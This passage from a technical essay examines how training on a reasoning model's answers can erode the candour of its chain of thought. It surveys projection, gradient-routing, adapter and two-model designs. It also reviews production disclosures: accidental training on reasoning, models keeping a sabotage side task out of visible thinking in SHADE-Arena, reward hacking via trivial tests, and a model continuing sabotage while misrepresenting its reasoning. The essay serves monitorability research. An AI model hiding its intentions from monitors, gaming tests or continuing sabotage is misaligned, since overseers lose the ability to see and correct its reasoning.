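and the remaining drift is at most ½μ‖d̃‖², where μ is the largest eigenvalue of F outside the protected directions. This works from the first step, because F isn't zero when the gradient of the divergence is. Whether it works well depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall. If a few hundred directions account for most of the drift, the output could train almost freely in the rest. If the eigenvalues fall slowly, the projection would miss most of the drift. Nobody appears to have measured this for reasoning tokens.

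Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, using the Fisher matrix to decide what counts as perpendicular. They report less forgetting, but they tested on small image benchmarks and used only the diagonal of the matrix. They also report that an earlier method, *ONG* (2025), lowered performance by combining Fisher rescaling with ordinary orthogonal projection.

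### A cheaper projection, tested on language models

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid storing gradients by working layer by layer. A linear layer multiplies its inputs K, with one column per token, by a weight matrix W. If training changes W by Δ and

ΔK = 0

then the layer's outputs on those inputs stay exactly as they were. The researchers ran 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, math and code through the original model, found the directions that the inputs hardly used, and confined every update to them. They then trained two chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, using only safety data.

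When Llama3-8B-Instruct was trained with the projection, harmful responses fell from 7.5% to 0.2% on one benchmark and from 34.2% to 16.8% on another. Accuracy on school math rose from 75.4% to 76.4%. The largest loss in general ability was on instruction following, which fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. Training with neither the projection nor a KL penalty damaged general ability much more, while a KL penalty preserved it but reduced safety. Each training step took 85 seconds with the projection and 108 with the penalty.

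This is the best evidence that always-on projection is practical in reinforcement learning on language models. It is weaker evidence that behavior stays fixed, because in the plots, the internal representations of general prompts shifted about as much as under the KL penalty.

To protect reasoning, K would hold the inputs at prompt and reasoning positions. If the weight update Δ satisfied ΔK = 0 in every layer and the other parameters stayed frozen, the model would process the recorded text exactly as before, however large the update. This guarantee is stronger than a first-order one, but Adam's rescaling could break either.

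An answer may share so many directions with its own reasoning that protecting the reasoning leaves few for the output to learn in. Niu and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they built the projection from 2,000 examples instead of 500. The model kept more of its general ability, but its safety improved less, which they attribute to the smaller space left for updates.

The next table compares the memory and time needed for an 8-billion-parameter model. The memory figures are estimates at two bytes per number, except in the last row. The researchers measured the times for CORD and null-space projection.

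| Method | Extra memory | Extra compute | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCGrad with a KL loss | 32 GB, half of it for the frozen copy | A second backward pass and a pass through the copy | Many task pairs, none of them reasoning and output |
| One-sided projection | 16 GB | Updates 1.78 times as long, whole iterations about 1.2 times (CORD, 3B model) | Image tasks, language-model agents |
| Orthogonal gradient descent, 200 gradients | 3.2 TB | 200 backward passes, then little per step | Small image classifiers |
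| 200 Fisher directions | 3.2 TB, or 16 GB for a 40-million-parameter adapter | At least 200 backward passes at each refresh | Only related methods, on small image benchmarks |
| Null-space projection | About 3 GB on the GPU | 5–8% longer steps than with no constraint | 7B and 8B chat models |

The Fisher method becomes computationally feasible for a developer who can train an adapter instead of the whole model. The projection itself, with 200 directions, takes less than a thousandth of the computation needed to train the full model on a million tokens.

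These methods would protect the reasoning only from updates on output tokens. A developer who wants the model to reason better has to remove the mask and let the reward train the reasoning as well. The developer could then apply projection to the output term alone, which would limit parametric spillover but not conditional spillover. The stored directions would also go out of date as the reasoning changed.

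### Gradient routing

Another approach leaves the direction of the update alone and restricts which weights it may touch. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this with one extra operation at chosen layers:

x = m · h + (1 − m) · sg(h)

Here h is the layer's activation, m is a mask that depends on the data, and sg is the stop-gradient function that Jia and colleagues also used. The mask doesn't change the network's output, but the gradient flows only where m is 1. After training, the researchers can ablate (delete or switch off) a region to remove what it learned.

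In their simplest experiment, they trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers. They routed gradients from the digits 0–4 to one half of the code and from 5–9 to the other, and a penalty discouraged the network from using more of the code than necessary. A separate decoder that saw only the second half could redraw 5–9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

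They then trained a 303-million-parameter language model and routed the gradient for the word "California" to a single dimension of its internal state. The dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, whose gradients they had not routed. They call this effect absorption. Once a region has learned a feature, the model uses it on related data, so other regions are less likely to learn it.

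One experiment with a 0.7-billion-parameter model routed the gradients from 20 virology-related words to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Those neurons were then deleted, and the model was retrained briefly on general text and then on two biology examples. Its loss on biology text was still 0.182 higher than it had been originally, compared with 0.032 higher on general text. In a reinforcement learning test, an agent on a small grid learned to reach two kinds of square, and routing placed each skill in its own module. With labels for 5% of the squares, the module for the wanted skill did about as well as the baselines with six times as many labels.

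In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that blocking gradients at activations, as this method does, still lets some weights in the protected region update, so they set the gradients of the protected weights to zero. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, with one attention head and 64 neurons per layer reserved for Spanish, and left some of the Spanish unlabeled. With the reserved region switched off, the rest of the model had learned about as much from 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens as it would normally learn from 965,000, a leak of 0.7%. Leakage shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. In a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the method had a compute penalty of about 5%.

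### Routing reasoning and output to different regions

A reasoning model's tokens would be easy to label for routing, since the marker that ends the chain of thought exactly separates reasoning tokens from output tokens. A developer could reserve some attention heads and neurons for the output and let gradients from output tokens update only those.

That would not protect the reasoning if the reserved region stayed active while the model reasoned, because its changed weights would still affect the chain of thought. Suppose that in the toy model, training on the output changes only b, but b also affects the reasoning logit, one fifth as strongly as it affects the output logit. Lowering the probability of a mention in the output to 0.10 would still lower the probability in the reasoning from 0.90 to 0.79. Absorption could make this worse, because if the output region learned to leave out admissions,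 the model might use the same feature while reasoning.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) shows how much gradient routing depends on switching off the region that holds the unwanted behavior. It routes reward hacking to a removable adapter. The model hacked by writing trivial tests in up to 38% of attempts while the adapter was active, but hacking of all kinds fell nearly to zero once it was removed.

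A design that does isolate the reasoning needs three restrictions, which follow from how a transformer works and which nobody seems to have tested together for this purpose:

1. Output tokens update only the reserved region. The embeddings and the last-layer matrix have to stay frozen too, since a word penalty can spread through the last layer alone. In the bilingual experiment, both languages updated the embeddings.
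2. No gradient from the output reaches other weights through attention to the reasoning.
3. The reserved region is off at every prompt and reasoning position, and comes on only after the marker.

Shilov and colleagues already use a version of the last restriction, setting the reserved weights to zero whenever the model trains on text labeled as English.

Mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router picks a few subnetworks (experts) for each token, are a natural place to try this. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) freezes the shared parameters of such a model and lets hazardous text update only certain experts, which general text can't select during training. Both kinds of text still update the routers, so some sharing remains. To separate reasoning from output, a fixed rule could replace the router's choice, using one set of experts before the marker that ends the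 reasoning and another after it, so that the output would have parameters of its own.

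## Giving reasoning and output separate parameters

Sending reasoning tokens and output tokens to different experts is one of several ways to give them separate weights. The smallest change adds a second matrix at the last layer, and the largest uses two complete models. The table lists these methods from least to most separation.

| Design | Weights that reasoning and output still share | Parametric spillover |
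|---|---|---|
| Separate output heads | Everything before the last layer | Continues through the earlier layers |
| Separate vocabularies | Everything between the embeddings and the last layer | Continues through those layers |
| Adapters switched at the marker | The base model | Stops if output training changes only the output's adapter |
| Separate experts | Attention layers, embeddings, last layer | Stops if output training changes only the output's experts |
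| Two full models | None | Stops |

The table leaves out conditional spillover because none of these designs prevents it. In all of them, the output still depends on the reasoning.

### Separate heads and vocabularies

In Tomihari's formula, penalizing a word in answers also makes it rarer in the reasoning, because both use the same last-layer matrix, or output head. Giving the output its own head blocks this route and adds relatively few parameters. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and feature vectors of 4,096 numbers, a second head has about 614 million parameters, less than 8% of an 8-billion-parameter model.

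All the earlier layers stay shared, and they determine what the feature vector contains. In the toy model with k = 1 and one head, the output penalty lowered the probability of a mention in the reasoning from 0.90 to 0.50. If the last layer accounts for half of k², the penalty would lower it only to 0.75 with two heads. Separate heads should help most when the penalty targets a particular word, and less when it targets an idea that the model can express in many ways, like the admissions that the judge penalized in the puzzle experiments.

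A reader of those experiments suggested separate vocabularies, one for the chain of thought and one for the output. Every word would have two token numbers, each with its own embedding and row in the last layer. Each token would identify which kind of text it belonged to, so the network might learn to treat the two more differently. But the layers in between would still process both with the same weights, and the output could still repeat an idea from the reasoning using its own tokens. Both suggestions remain untested as remedies for spillover.

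### Adapters that switch at the marker

A LoRA adapter normally applies to every token. Shah and Wagle (2026), in *MoLora*, show that a model can instead switch adapters from one token to the next within a single forward pass. Token i goes through the frozen matrix W and through whichever adapter a routing rule r(i) selects:

h_i = x_i W + x_i A_{r(i)} B_{r(i)}

The software groups the tokens by adapter and processes all the groups together. In a test on Qwen3-4B with four adapters in use, this took 41.5 milliseconds, compared with 179 for a system that made a separate pass for each adapter. When every token used the same adapter, the two systems were equally fast.

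One of their routing rules uses only the token's number, since some models that handle both text and images reserve a range of numbers for each. A reasoning model with two vocabularies could use the same rule, and one with a single vocabulary could switch adapters at the marker that ends the chain of thought. Their other rule is a small trained network that chooses and blends adapters according to the content. With four adapters and this router, Qwen3-1.7B outscored Qwen3-8B on four reasoning benchmarks. But a learned router would be a poor choice for isolating the reasoning, because it might select the output's adapter while the model is still reasoning.

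Switching adapters partway through a response raises the question of what happens to the text already written. An ordinary adapter changes the keys and values at every position, so the model has to process the whole text again when the adapter comes on. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, avoid this by leaving the weights unchanged for all tokens before the activation point. The keys, for example, become

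K = X W^K before activation, and K = X (W^K + Δ^K) from then on

where Δ^K is the adapter's correction. They prove that every internal state before the activation point is identical to the base model's.

If the adapter activates at the marker that ends the reasoning, and training on the output changes only the adapter, the same network writes the chain of thought before and after that training. This design meets all three restrictions that gradient routing would need. It also lets the developer keep training the base model to reason better, though those updates would affect the output too.

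Greenewald and colleagues developed the method to save computation, and they trained their adapters by supervised fine-tuning for tasks such as evaluating an answer. They expect it to work in reinforcement learning but did not test this. Their activated adapters sometimes needed a higher rank than ordinary ones, which they attribute to the loss of the attention path. An ordinary adapter can change how the model encodes earlier text to make the information needed for the answer accessible, but an activated one must use the base model's encoding unchanged.

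*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) adds the method to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The base model and its adapters can reuse each other's stored keys and values for any text before the activation point, so an output adapter wouldn't have to reprocess a long chain of thought.

### One adapter for the reasoning, another for the answer

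Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, built a system that switches adapters at the end of the reasoning. They wanted models to obey instructions while reasoning, such as not to repeat a user's password. They fine-tuned 18 adapters for each model, then picked the one with which the model best followed instructions in its reasoning and the one with which it best followed them in its answers. The model writes its chain of thought with the first adapter, then the software unloads that adapter and loads the second for the answer.

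The table shows the percentage of instructions that Qwen3 models followed in their answers on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark.

| Model | Original model | Reasoning adapter throughout | Switch to answer adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.3 | 37.2 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.7 | 40.9 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0 | 47.5 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.9 | 54.4 | 87.0 |

The same adapter generated the reasoning in the last two columns, and switching adapters for the answer removed most of the damage seen in the middle column. Most of that damage therefore came from the adapter's weights acting on the answer. The comparison doesn't cleanly measure how training on reasoning affects answers, or the reverse, because the training examples contained both.

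Results on a set of math questions with added instructions also show how closely two sets of weights stay connected through the text. With the answer adapter on throughout, Qwen3-8B followed 61.2% of the instructions in its answers. With the reasoning adapter on for the chain of thought and the same answer adapter on for the answer, it followed 76.4%. The same weights produced the answer in both cases, so the difference came from the reasoning. If an output's compliance with an instruction depends this much on the reasoning, a reward for compliance will put pressure on the reasoning whichever weights produce it.

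Switching adapters also improved scores on two privacy benchmarks by about 22 points on average, though it sometimes reduced task performance. But Puerto and colleagues got these results by training the reasoning directly, and a developer who relies on candid reasoning would want to avoid doing that.

The boundary between reasoning and output is harder to identify in agents. *WeAct* (2026) describes a research agent that switches among separately trained adapters for planning, searching and writing, with at most one active at a time. Each adapter covers a stage, so it can generate both reasoning and tool calls, and parametric spillover could still occur within that stage. Finer divisions proved unstable because small changes in the labeling rules moved the same operation from one stage to another. To separate an agent's reasoning from its actions, a developer would need a marker at every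 transition between them.

### A dual-adapter study that doesn't test isolation

Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026), in *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, also trained one adapter for reasoning and another for answers, and found no benefit. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to sort financial headlines into 35 event types, using 200,000 examples with labels and reasoning from the larger Qwen3-32B. The loss was a weighted average,

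L = λ · L_label + (1 − λ) · L_trace

where L_trace covers the reasoning tokens. The label adapter learned only from the label term, and the reasoning adapter learned from both terms. The two adapters had a combined rank of 32, which the researchers divided equally or three to one in either direction.

Using separate parameters for reasoning and output never did better than a single rank-32 adapter trained on the same loss, and both did worse than training on labels alone. In one configuration, the single adapter gave the right event type the highest probability for 72.2% of headlines, compared with 83.3% after label-only training.

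The study never gave reasoning and output separate parameters, so its result isn't evidence that doing so doesn't help. Both adapters were active on every token, and the researchers merged them into one correction to the weights before testing. The label loss also updated the reasoning adapter. The evaluation ran with thinking switched off, so the models wrote no reasoning in which spillover could have appeared. A test of isolation would turn each adapter on only for its own tokens, keep the label loss from updating the reasoning adapter, and compare the chains of thought before and after training.

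Another of their results is more relevant to spillover. When they set λ to 1, the loss covered only the labels, but each label still followed a chain of thought in the training text. When tested without reasoning, the model in the same configuration gave the right event type the highest probability for only 56.7% of headlines, compared with 52.6% for the original model. Ashkboos and colleagues attribute the small gain to the difference in context between training and testing. The reasoning had probably already settled on an event type, which would have made the label easy to predict and given training little reason to change the weights. If so, output training should cause little parametric spillover when the desired output already follows from the reasoning, and more when the output has to depart from it, as it does under a penalty for admitting a shortcut.

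### Separate experts

Experts usually hold most of the weights in a mixture-of-experts model, so reserving some experts for the output would give it far more capacity than a low-rank adapter would. Shah and Wagle point out that essentially the same software sends tokens to adapters and to experts, so a fixed switch at the marker would be practical here too.

However, the developer would have to freeze the shared layers during output training and block the output's gradient through attention, as with gradient routing. Dividing a fixed number of experts between the reasoning and the output also leaves fewer for each.

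### Shoggoth and Face

Using two full models blocks the gradient path through attention without any extra step. The second model receives the reasoning only as text and computes its own keys and values from it, so its loss has no gradient with respect to the first model's weights.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed this design to keep the chain of thought honest. He had argued since 2023 that training bad thoughts out of a chain of thought would only hide them. He first called the two models the Shoggoth and the Face, after a popular cartoon of a language model as a shapeless monster wearing a smiley mask. The Shoggoth reasons, and the Face reads that reasoning and writes the answer the user sees. Training can make the Face polite, tactful or even evasive without changing the Shoggoth's weights. Later discussions call the Shoggoth the Mind.

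Kokotajlo often paired the split with a paraphraser, another model that rewords the reasoning before anything else reads it, to destroy any hidden code. In a comment on Abram Demski's post *o1 is a bad idea*, he ranked four kinds of system from safest to least safe:

1. Models with light training on human feedback, joined together by ordinary software.
2. Models trained to write long chains of thought, with protections such as the split and the paraphraser.
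3. The same models without the protections.
4. Models that reason in internal activations instead of text.

He predicted that the ranking by capability would be the exact reverse, so he expected the protections to reduce performance somewhat. He hoped that enough research could keep the industry at the second stage for some time, possibly until human-level AI arrives.

Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the post that training like o1's rewards any pattern in the reasoning that leads to better answers, including patterns that mean nothing to a human reader. Having another model write the output doesn't address this. A paraphraser might, but Demski thought it would have to reword the text very thoroughly and resist manipulation by the text it was rewording.

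In other discussions of the split, Demski compared it to a child's diary that a parent secretly reads. The child may not write honestly, but the parent will sometimes learn something. Similarly, a candid chain of thought would sometimes reveal that the model's answer was deceptive, and an unreliable lie detector is better than none. His main doubt was about how a company would respond. A company that had promised not to train on the reasoning could only discard a deceptive model, and he thought it would be more likely to find excuses not to. He considered the split a great scientific experiment but thought it made little sense as a safety method for deployed systems.

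One participant expected that a fairly weak Face, perhaps Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would be enough, and that it would also be less able to scheme without written reasoning. Demski replied that he was concerned about what would happen as such systems became more capable.

### What happened when two models shared the work

The puzzle experiments included a simplified version of the split, tested on the detector puzzle. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two separate models together, one to write the chain of thought and the other to write the output, and penalized the word "detector" in the output. In some runs the word still appeared in the reasoning, and in others it became much rarer. The researchers took this as some positive evidence for the split, and the remaining spillover as some evidence for the conditional route.

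A small calculation shows how the results could vary so much. Suppose the Face uses the word only if the reasoning contains it. The Mind writes the word with probability m, and the Face then repeats it with probability q, so the expected penalty is proportional to mq. Both probabilities start at 0.90, which puts the word in 81% of outputs, and training continues until it appears in 10%. Under plain gradient steps, with the Mind learning ρ times as fast as the Face, the odds a = m/(1 − m) and b = q/(1 − q) always satisfy

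a + log a − ρ(b + log b) = constant

| Who learns from the penalty | Word in the reasoning (m) | Face repeats it (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Face | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Both, the Mind half as fast | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Both, equally fast | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Both, the Mind twice as fast | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Only the Mind | 0.11 | 0.90 |

The training pressure on each model depends on what the other does. Once the Face rarely repeats the word, training barely discourages the Mind from writing it in the reasoning. If the Mind drops the word first, the Face has little to suppress. In a real run, chance could decide which model adapts first even if their learning rates are equal. That would produce the kind of variation the team saw, though they did not test this explanation.

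Another reader suggested training a strong model to help a weaker one that stays frozen. The reader hoped that the strong model would have no incentive to flatter its partner, and that the partner might refuse to carry out a cheating plan. With an output penalty, however, a frozen Face is the worst case in the table, because the Face can't adapt and training can respond to the penalty only by changing the reasoning.

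### Rewarding the Mind only for the task

In reply to a question about the word penalties, the team sketched a way to close the conditional route. Write their reward as T − P, where T is the task reward and P the penalty. The team proposed removing the penalty from the reasoning's share of the update. With two models, the updates are then

Mind: T · ∇log p_mind(c | x)

Face: (T − P) · ∇log p_face(o | x, c)

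A statement in the reasoning then changes the Mind's expected reward by g, the statement's effect on the chance of a correct answer, instead of by g − λh. This matches the first row of the table, where the word stays in the reasoning.

The reward can be split within a single model, but parametric spillover would remain. The team therefore suggested combining split rewards with separate models, though they had not yet tested the combination.

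The method requires a reward that the developer can divide. This is easy when a program checks the solution and a separate judge applies the penalty, but a preference model combines usefulness and appearance in a single score. The developer could withhold that score from the Mind and train it only on tasks with checkable answers. The Mind would then miss planning improvements like those Bhaskar and colleagues got from a preference reward.

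### What the split costs

Using two models takes more memory because both sets of weights must be available. The Face also has to process the prompt and the entire chain of thought before it can write anything. The team put the upper limit at twice the compute of ordinary generation, since a developer could run both models at every token and use whichever prediction was needed. Their two-model runs with the judge penalty took 30% longer than single-model runs for the same number of episodes, though the team had not tried to optimize the two-model runs and used the same model for both roles.

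A smaller Face would considerably reduce the total compute. Suppose the prompt is 500 tokens, the chain of thought 9,000 and the output 500, leaving aside the extra compute that attention needs over long texts. A single model processes 10,000 tokens. With a Face of equal size, the Mind processes 9,500 tokens and the Face 10,000, so together they use 1.95 times as much compute as the single model. If the Face is a tenth of the size, they use only 1.05 times as much. The Face can also read the reasoning much faster than the Mind wrote it, because it processes many tokens in parallel.

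Cost may therefore be a weaker objection than it seems. One reader noted that some companies already seem to pass the chain of thought to a second model, which summarizes it for users. Those companies would already have part of the necessary system. An activated adapter would be cheaper than a second model because it adds few weights and can reuse the stored keys and values, but it provides much less separate capacity for producing the output.

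### Links that remain

Even with separate weights and split rewards, the Mind reads what the Face wrote earlier in a conversation. In the rigged puzzle, the model saw its previous commands and explanations before each new turn. If a penalized Face has just written that it couldn't read the checking program, the Mind has that claim in its context when it starts its next chain of thought, and may make similar claims. A developer could show the Mind only the commands and their results. That would work for a puzzle, but in a conversation the Mind needs to see what the user was told.

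The task reward also connects the two models, because it depends on what the Face does with the reasoning. Suppose the penalty makes the Face less likely to use the stored answer when the reasoning openly mentions the file, so that it passes 85% of the time after such reasoning and 95% of the time after reasoning that just gives the number. The task reward alone would then favor the vaguer reasoning by 0.10, although the penalty applied only to the Face. Demski made the more general point that training teaches the Mind to produce reasoning that helps a deceptive Face, even if it doesn't teach the Mind itself to deceive anyone.

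Separation also can't undo earlier training. If both models start from a checkpoint already trained on outputs with shared weights, the Mind inherits any spillover from that stage. For both roles, the team used Qwen3-4B, which its developers had already trained as a reasoning model and chat assistant. A cleaner experiment would split the models before any preference training. Both models could still start from the same pretrained network, as long as no output-trained weights went back into the Mind.

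Later training could undo the separation. A company might fine-tune the Mind on the Face's polished answers, or use the pair's conversations to train a successor with a single set of weights. Demski considered a plan that discards the Face after training and then aligns the Mind directly. He worried that the Mind would by then have learned to reason openly about deception, and that further training would remove some of that reasoning and hide the rest. He suggested instead keeping only the pair's honest examples and using them to train a new system from the original pretrained model.

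## What production models show

Commercial reasoning models get far more training than the small models in the puzzle experiments, and their developers only partly disclose the mixture of rewards they use. Outsiders can't repeat that training with one reward removed, so they infer causes from the finished models and from what the companies publish. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made some of the most useful disclosures, several of which concern mistakes.

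### When the reward could see the reasoning

In an April 2026 risk update on its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that a technical error had given the code that computes rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, or a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to keep secrets or reason opaquely.

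Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 had reported a much smaller error. The reward took the reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly late in training. In all of these episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), a Redwood Research post by Alex Mallen and Ryan Greenblatt, reports that Anthropic also exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to the training signal, apparently because it had not decided whether avoiding this was a priority. According to a comment on the post, the same problem affected Opus 4.7 in 7.8% of episodes and Opus 4.8 to a much lesser extent.

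A company can mistakenly believe that it trains only on outputs. In its February 2026 sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not train models in ways that would directly give them an incentive to make their reasoning look a particular way. In the April update, Anthropic added "generally" to that statement and then described the 8% error.

Mallen and Greenblatt think inspecting 100 random reward inputs would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of including at least one faulty episode. For an error that affects 0.01% of episodes, the chance is 1%. They also suggest an automated test that changes only the chain of thought in an episode and checks whether the reward changes.

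That test would also settle a dispute among the post's readers. One argued that the reasoning was irrelevant to the reward in these episodes, since a grader for a computer task only has to check whether the model completed it. Another replied that a preference model would mark down a stated intention to cheat, even if it was instructed to judge only the result. Anthropic's update supports the second reader for at least some episodes, because it lists preference models among the graders that saw the reasoning.

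### Why these errors make spillover harder to estimate

In the exposed episodes, the reward could depend on the reasoning itself, so any resulting change is an effect of direct pressure, not feedback spillover. Both effects can remove the same sentences from the chain of thought, and the finished model doesn't show which one removed them.

Suppose a model loses one point in every exposed episode where its reasoning admits a shortcut. If 8% of episodes are exposed, the average pressure on the reasoning across training is 0.08. In the earlier example of conditional spillover, an output penalty of 1 put a pressure of 0.5 on the reasoning. If 16% of episodes had such a penalty, spillover would also contribute 0.08 on average. To separate the two effects, an outsider would need to know how many episodes penalized the output in this way, which Anthropic has not published.

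These averages also don't show when in training the errors occurred. Mallen and Greenblatt consider it plausible that even the error below 0.01% affected behavior, because the affected episodes were concentrated near the end of training.

### Greenblatt's conjecture

Greenblatt thinks Anthropic's models put much less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, largely because Anthropic's training has in effect optimized against the chain of thought. But he doesn't think the accidental exposures are the main cause. In an appendix to the Redwood Research post, he suggests that the models don't distinguish strongly between the thinking field and the output, and sometimes think in the output.

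If a model represents its chain of thought and its output similarly, parametric spillover should be large, as it was in the toy model when the shared fraction was high. When the model thinks in its output, graders score that thinking directly. The model learns to think in ways graders reward, and this habit may carry over to its chain of thought.

Greenblatt also considers a second explanation plausible. Before reinforcement learning, developers often "warm-start" a model by fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning. If those examples come from models that clearly did some reasoning without writing it down, the new model may learn to do the same on many kinds of tasks. The missing reasoning would then come from this fine-tuning rather than from later rewards on the model's output.

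Anthropic's disclosures make this explanation more credible. Early on, the company trained Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. This lineage goes back to models that Anthropic says had some incentive to minimize harmful content in their reasoning. Anthropic also screened some of Mythos Preview's fine-tuning data using filters with access to the chain of thought. A model could therefore inherit the effects of direct pressure that its developer stopped applying generations earlier.

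Greenblatt expects training against the chain of thought to affect mostly the parts a model doesn't need to write. He doubts it makes models much better at doing hard reasoning without writing it down. This fits the puzzle experiments, where the statements that disappeared were ones the model didn't need.

By contrast, Mallen and Greenblatt praised OpenAI in April 2026 for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping optimization pressure off its models' chains of thought, and noted that its o3 model readily described its intent to misbehave. Part of their evidence was secondhand, since they had heard that some OpenAI employees put a lot of effort into this. The companies' models also differ in training data, reward design and much else, so the comparison can't show that weak separation is the cause.

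Greenblatt may at first have disagreed with the claim that the reasoning of Anthropic's models was under significant optimization pressure. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post about strange language in chains of thought, recalls that Greenblatt did disagree and later changed his mind.

### How differently models write in the two places

Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied directly to the conjecture, but it had already described some of the behavior the conjecture is based on. In February, it reported that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 occasionally write text resembling their extended thinking (Anthropic's name for the chain of thought) in messages to the user. It also found that Opus 4.6 reasoned in the same kind of ordinary language it used in its responses.

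Other observers have seen models reason outside the space set aside for thinking. The research group Epoch AI found that when Opus 4.5 could work over many turns, it scored the same on a very hard math benchmark at every thinking budget. A larger budget did help on a single-turn math test. Epoch suggested that the model may have used the extra turns to make up for thinking less. The essay *What is reasoning* describes older models that, with thinking disabled, wrote their thoughts into a command-line tool and sent them to a destination that discards all text.

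o3 seems to separate its chain of thought from its final answers more sharply. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) includes excerpts from the model's reasoning before safety training. In one, o3 describes its "analysis channel" as internal and raises the concern that someone may monitor the code it runs there. It also used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever might be grading it, and the meanings of these words shifted during training. Ordinary answers to users would rarely contain such language.

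Style is weak evidence, though, because Opus 4.6 could have learned to write ordinary English in both its reasoning and its output from its warm-start examples, and still treat the two as separate. A better measure would compare how well a model follows the same instruction in each.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) covers the reasoning half of that comparison. The researchers built over 13,000 tasks that pair a benchmark problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. Thirteen reasoning models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Often a model noted in its reasoning that it was breaking the instruction and kept breaking it. The Qwen3 models that Puerto and colleagues tested complied far more often in their answers, but the instructions were different,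 and a rule is harder to follow throughout a long chain of thought than in a short answer.

Compliance also fell as models reasoned for longer and as they went through more reinforcement learning. In a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on math, it dropped more than tenfold. Training on correct answers may therefore push reasoning away from how a model normally writes to users, which should reduce parametric spillover from later training on outputs.

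A reader pointed out that Claude models scored relatively high on this test, which would fit weak separation. One of the researchers replied that recent Claude models scored lower than older ones, and guessed that the newer models had more reinforcement learning and that Anthropic had put direct pressure on the reasoning of older ones, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7. A commenter on the Redwood post said that Opus 4.8 has the least controllable reasoning of any Anthropic model in some time. If weak separation caused the high scores, it may be becoming less of a problem.

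### Comparing one Claude model with the next

The largest measured change in Claude's reasoning comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model is told to complete a long task and a harmful side task without looking suspicious to a monitor. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning in 74% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 26%.

Opus 4.6 seems to have become better at keeping the side task out of its visible thinking, but not at sabotage in general. With thinking on, it completed the side task undetected 18% of the time, significantly more than earlier models. With thinking off, its rate was 16%, compared with 26% for Opus 4.5. When both models had a scratchpad that the monitor couldn't see, they did about equally well. But the test instructs the model to be discreet, so the result shows what Opus 4.6 can leave out on request, which may differ from what it leaves out on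 its own.

Anthropic suggested two possible reasons why its newer models can leave the side task out: the reasoning data from earlier models and the habit of writing thinking-like text to users. These are close to Greenblatt's explanations. Both also apply to Opus 4.5, so neither explains the drop from 74% to 26% unless it became stronger in the newer model.

The exposure errors fit the timing better. Anthropic (2025) said in a December revision of the Opus 4.5 system card that it had continued to avoid training on the chain of thought, and it doesn't list Opus 4.5 among the models that the larger error affected.

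The comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, however, suggests that exposure did not cause most of the problem. Opus 4.8 had much less exposure, but according to the comment on the Redwood post, this made no significant difference to its stealth in SHADE-Arena or its scores on tests of monitorability. Exposure could still be the main cause if Opus 4.8 learned its reasoning style from transcripts of affected models, as in the warm-start explanation.

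Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026) reports that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activations, found signs in about 29% of behavioral-test transcripts that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested, though it didn't mention this in its written reasoning. This omission is also hard to interpret, because the model may not need written reasoning to form such a suspicion, in which case it could occur without any special training pressure.

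In another test, the model had to continue a session in which it had already begun to undermine a research project. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, an early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its output was much more likely to misrepresent its reasoning. This is evidence against weak separation between reasoning and output in this model, because a model that treated the two alike would be less likely to write different things in them.

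### Disclosures that would separate the explanations

The three explanations predict changes at different points in training, so a developer could test them by comparing checkpoints (copies of the model) saved between stages.

| Main cause | Reasoning just after the warm start | After training with output-only rewards | Where omissions should be most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure errors | Candid | Little change | Exposed areas, such as computer use and office tasks |
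| Weak separation | Candid | Less candid | Tasks where graders score the output's style or safety |
| Warm-start data | Already incomplete | Little change | Tasks like those in the warm-start examples |

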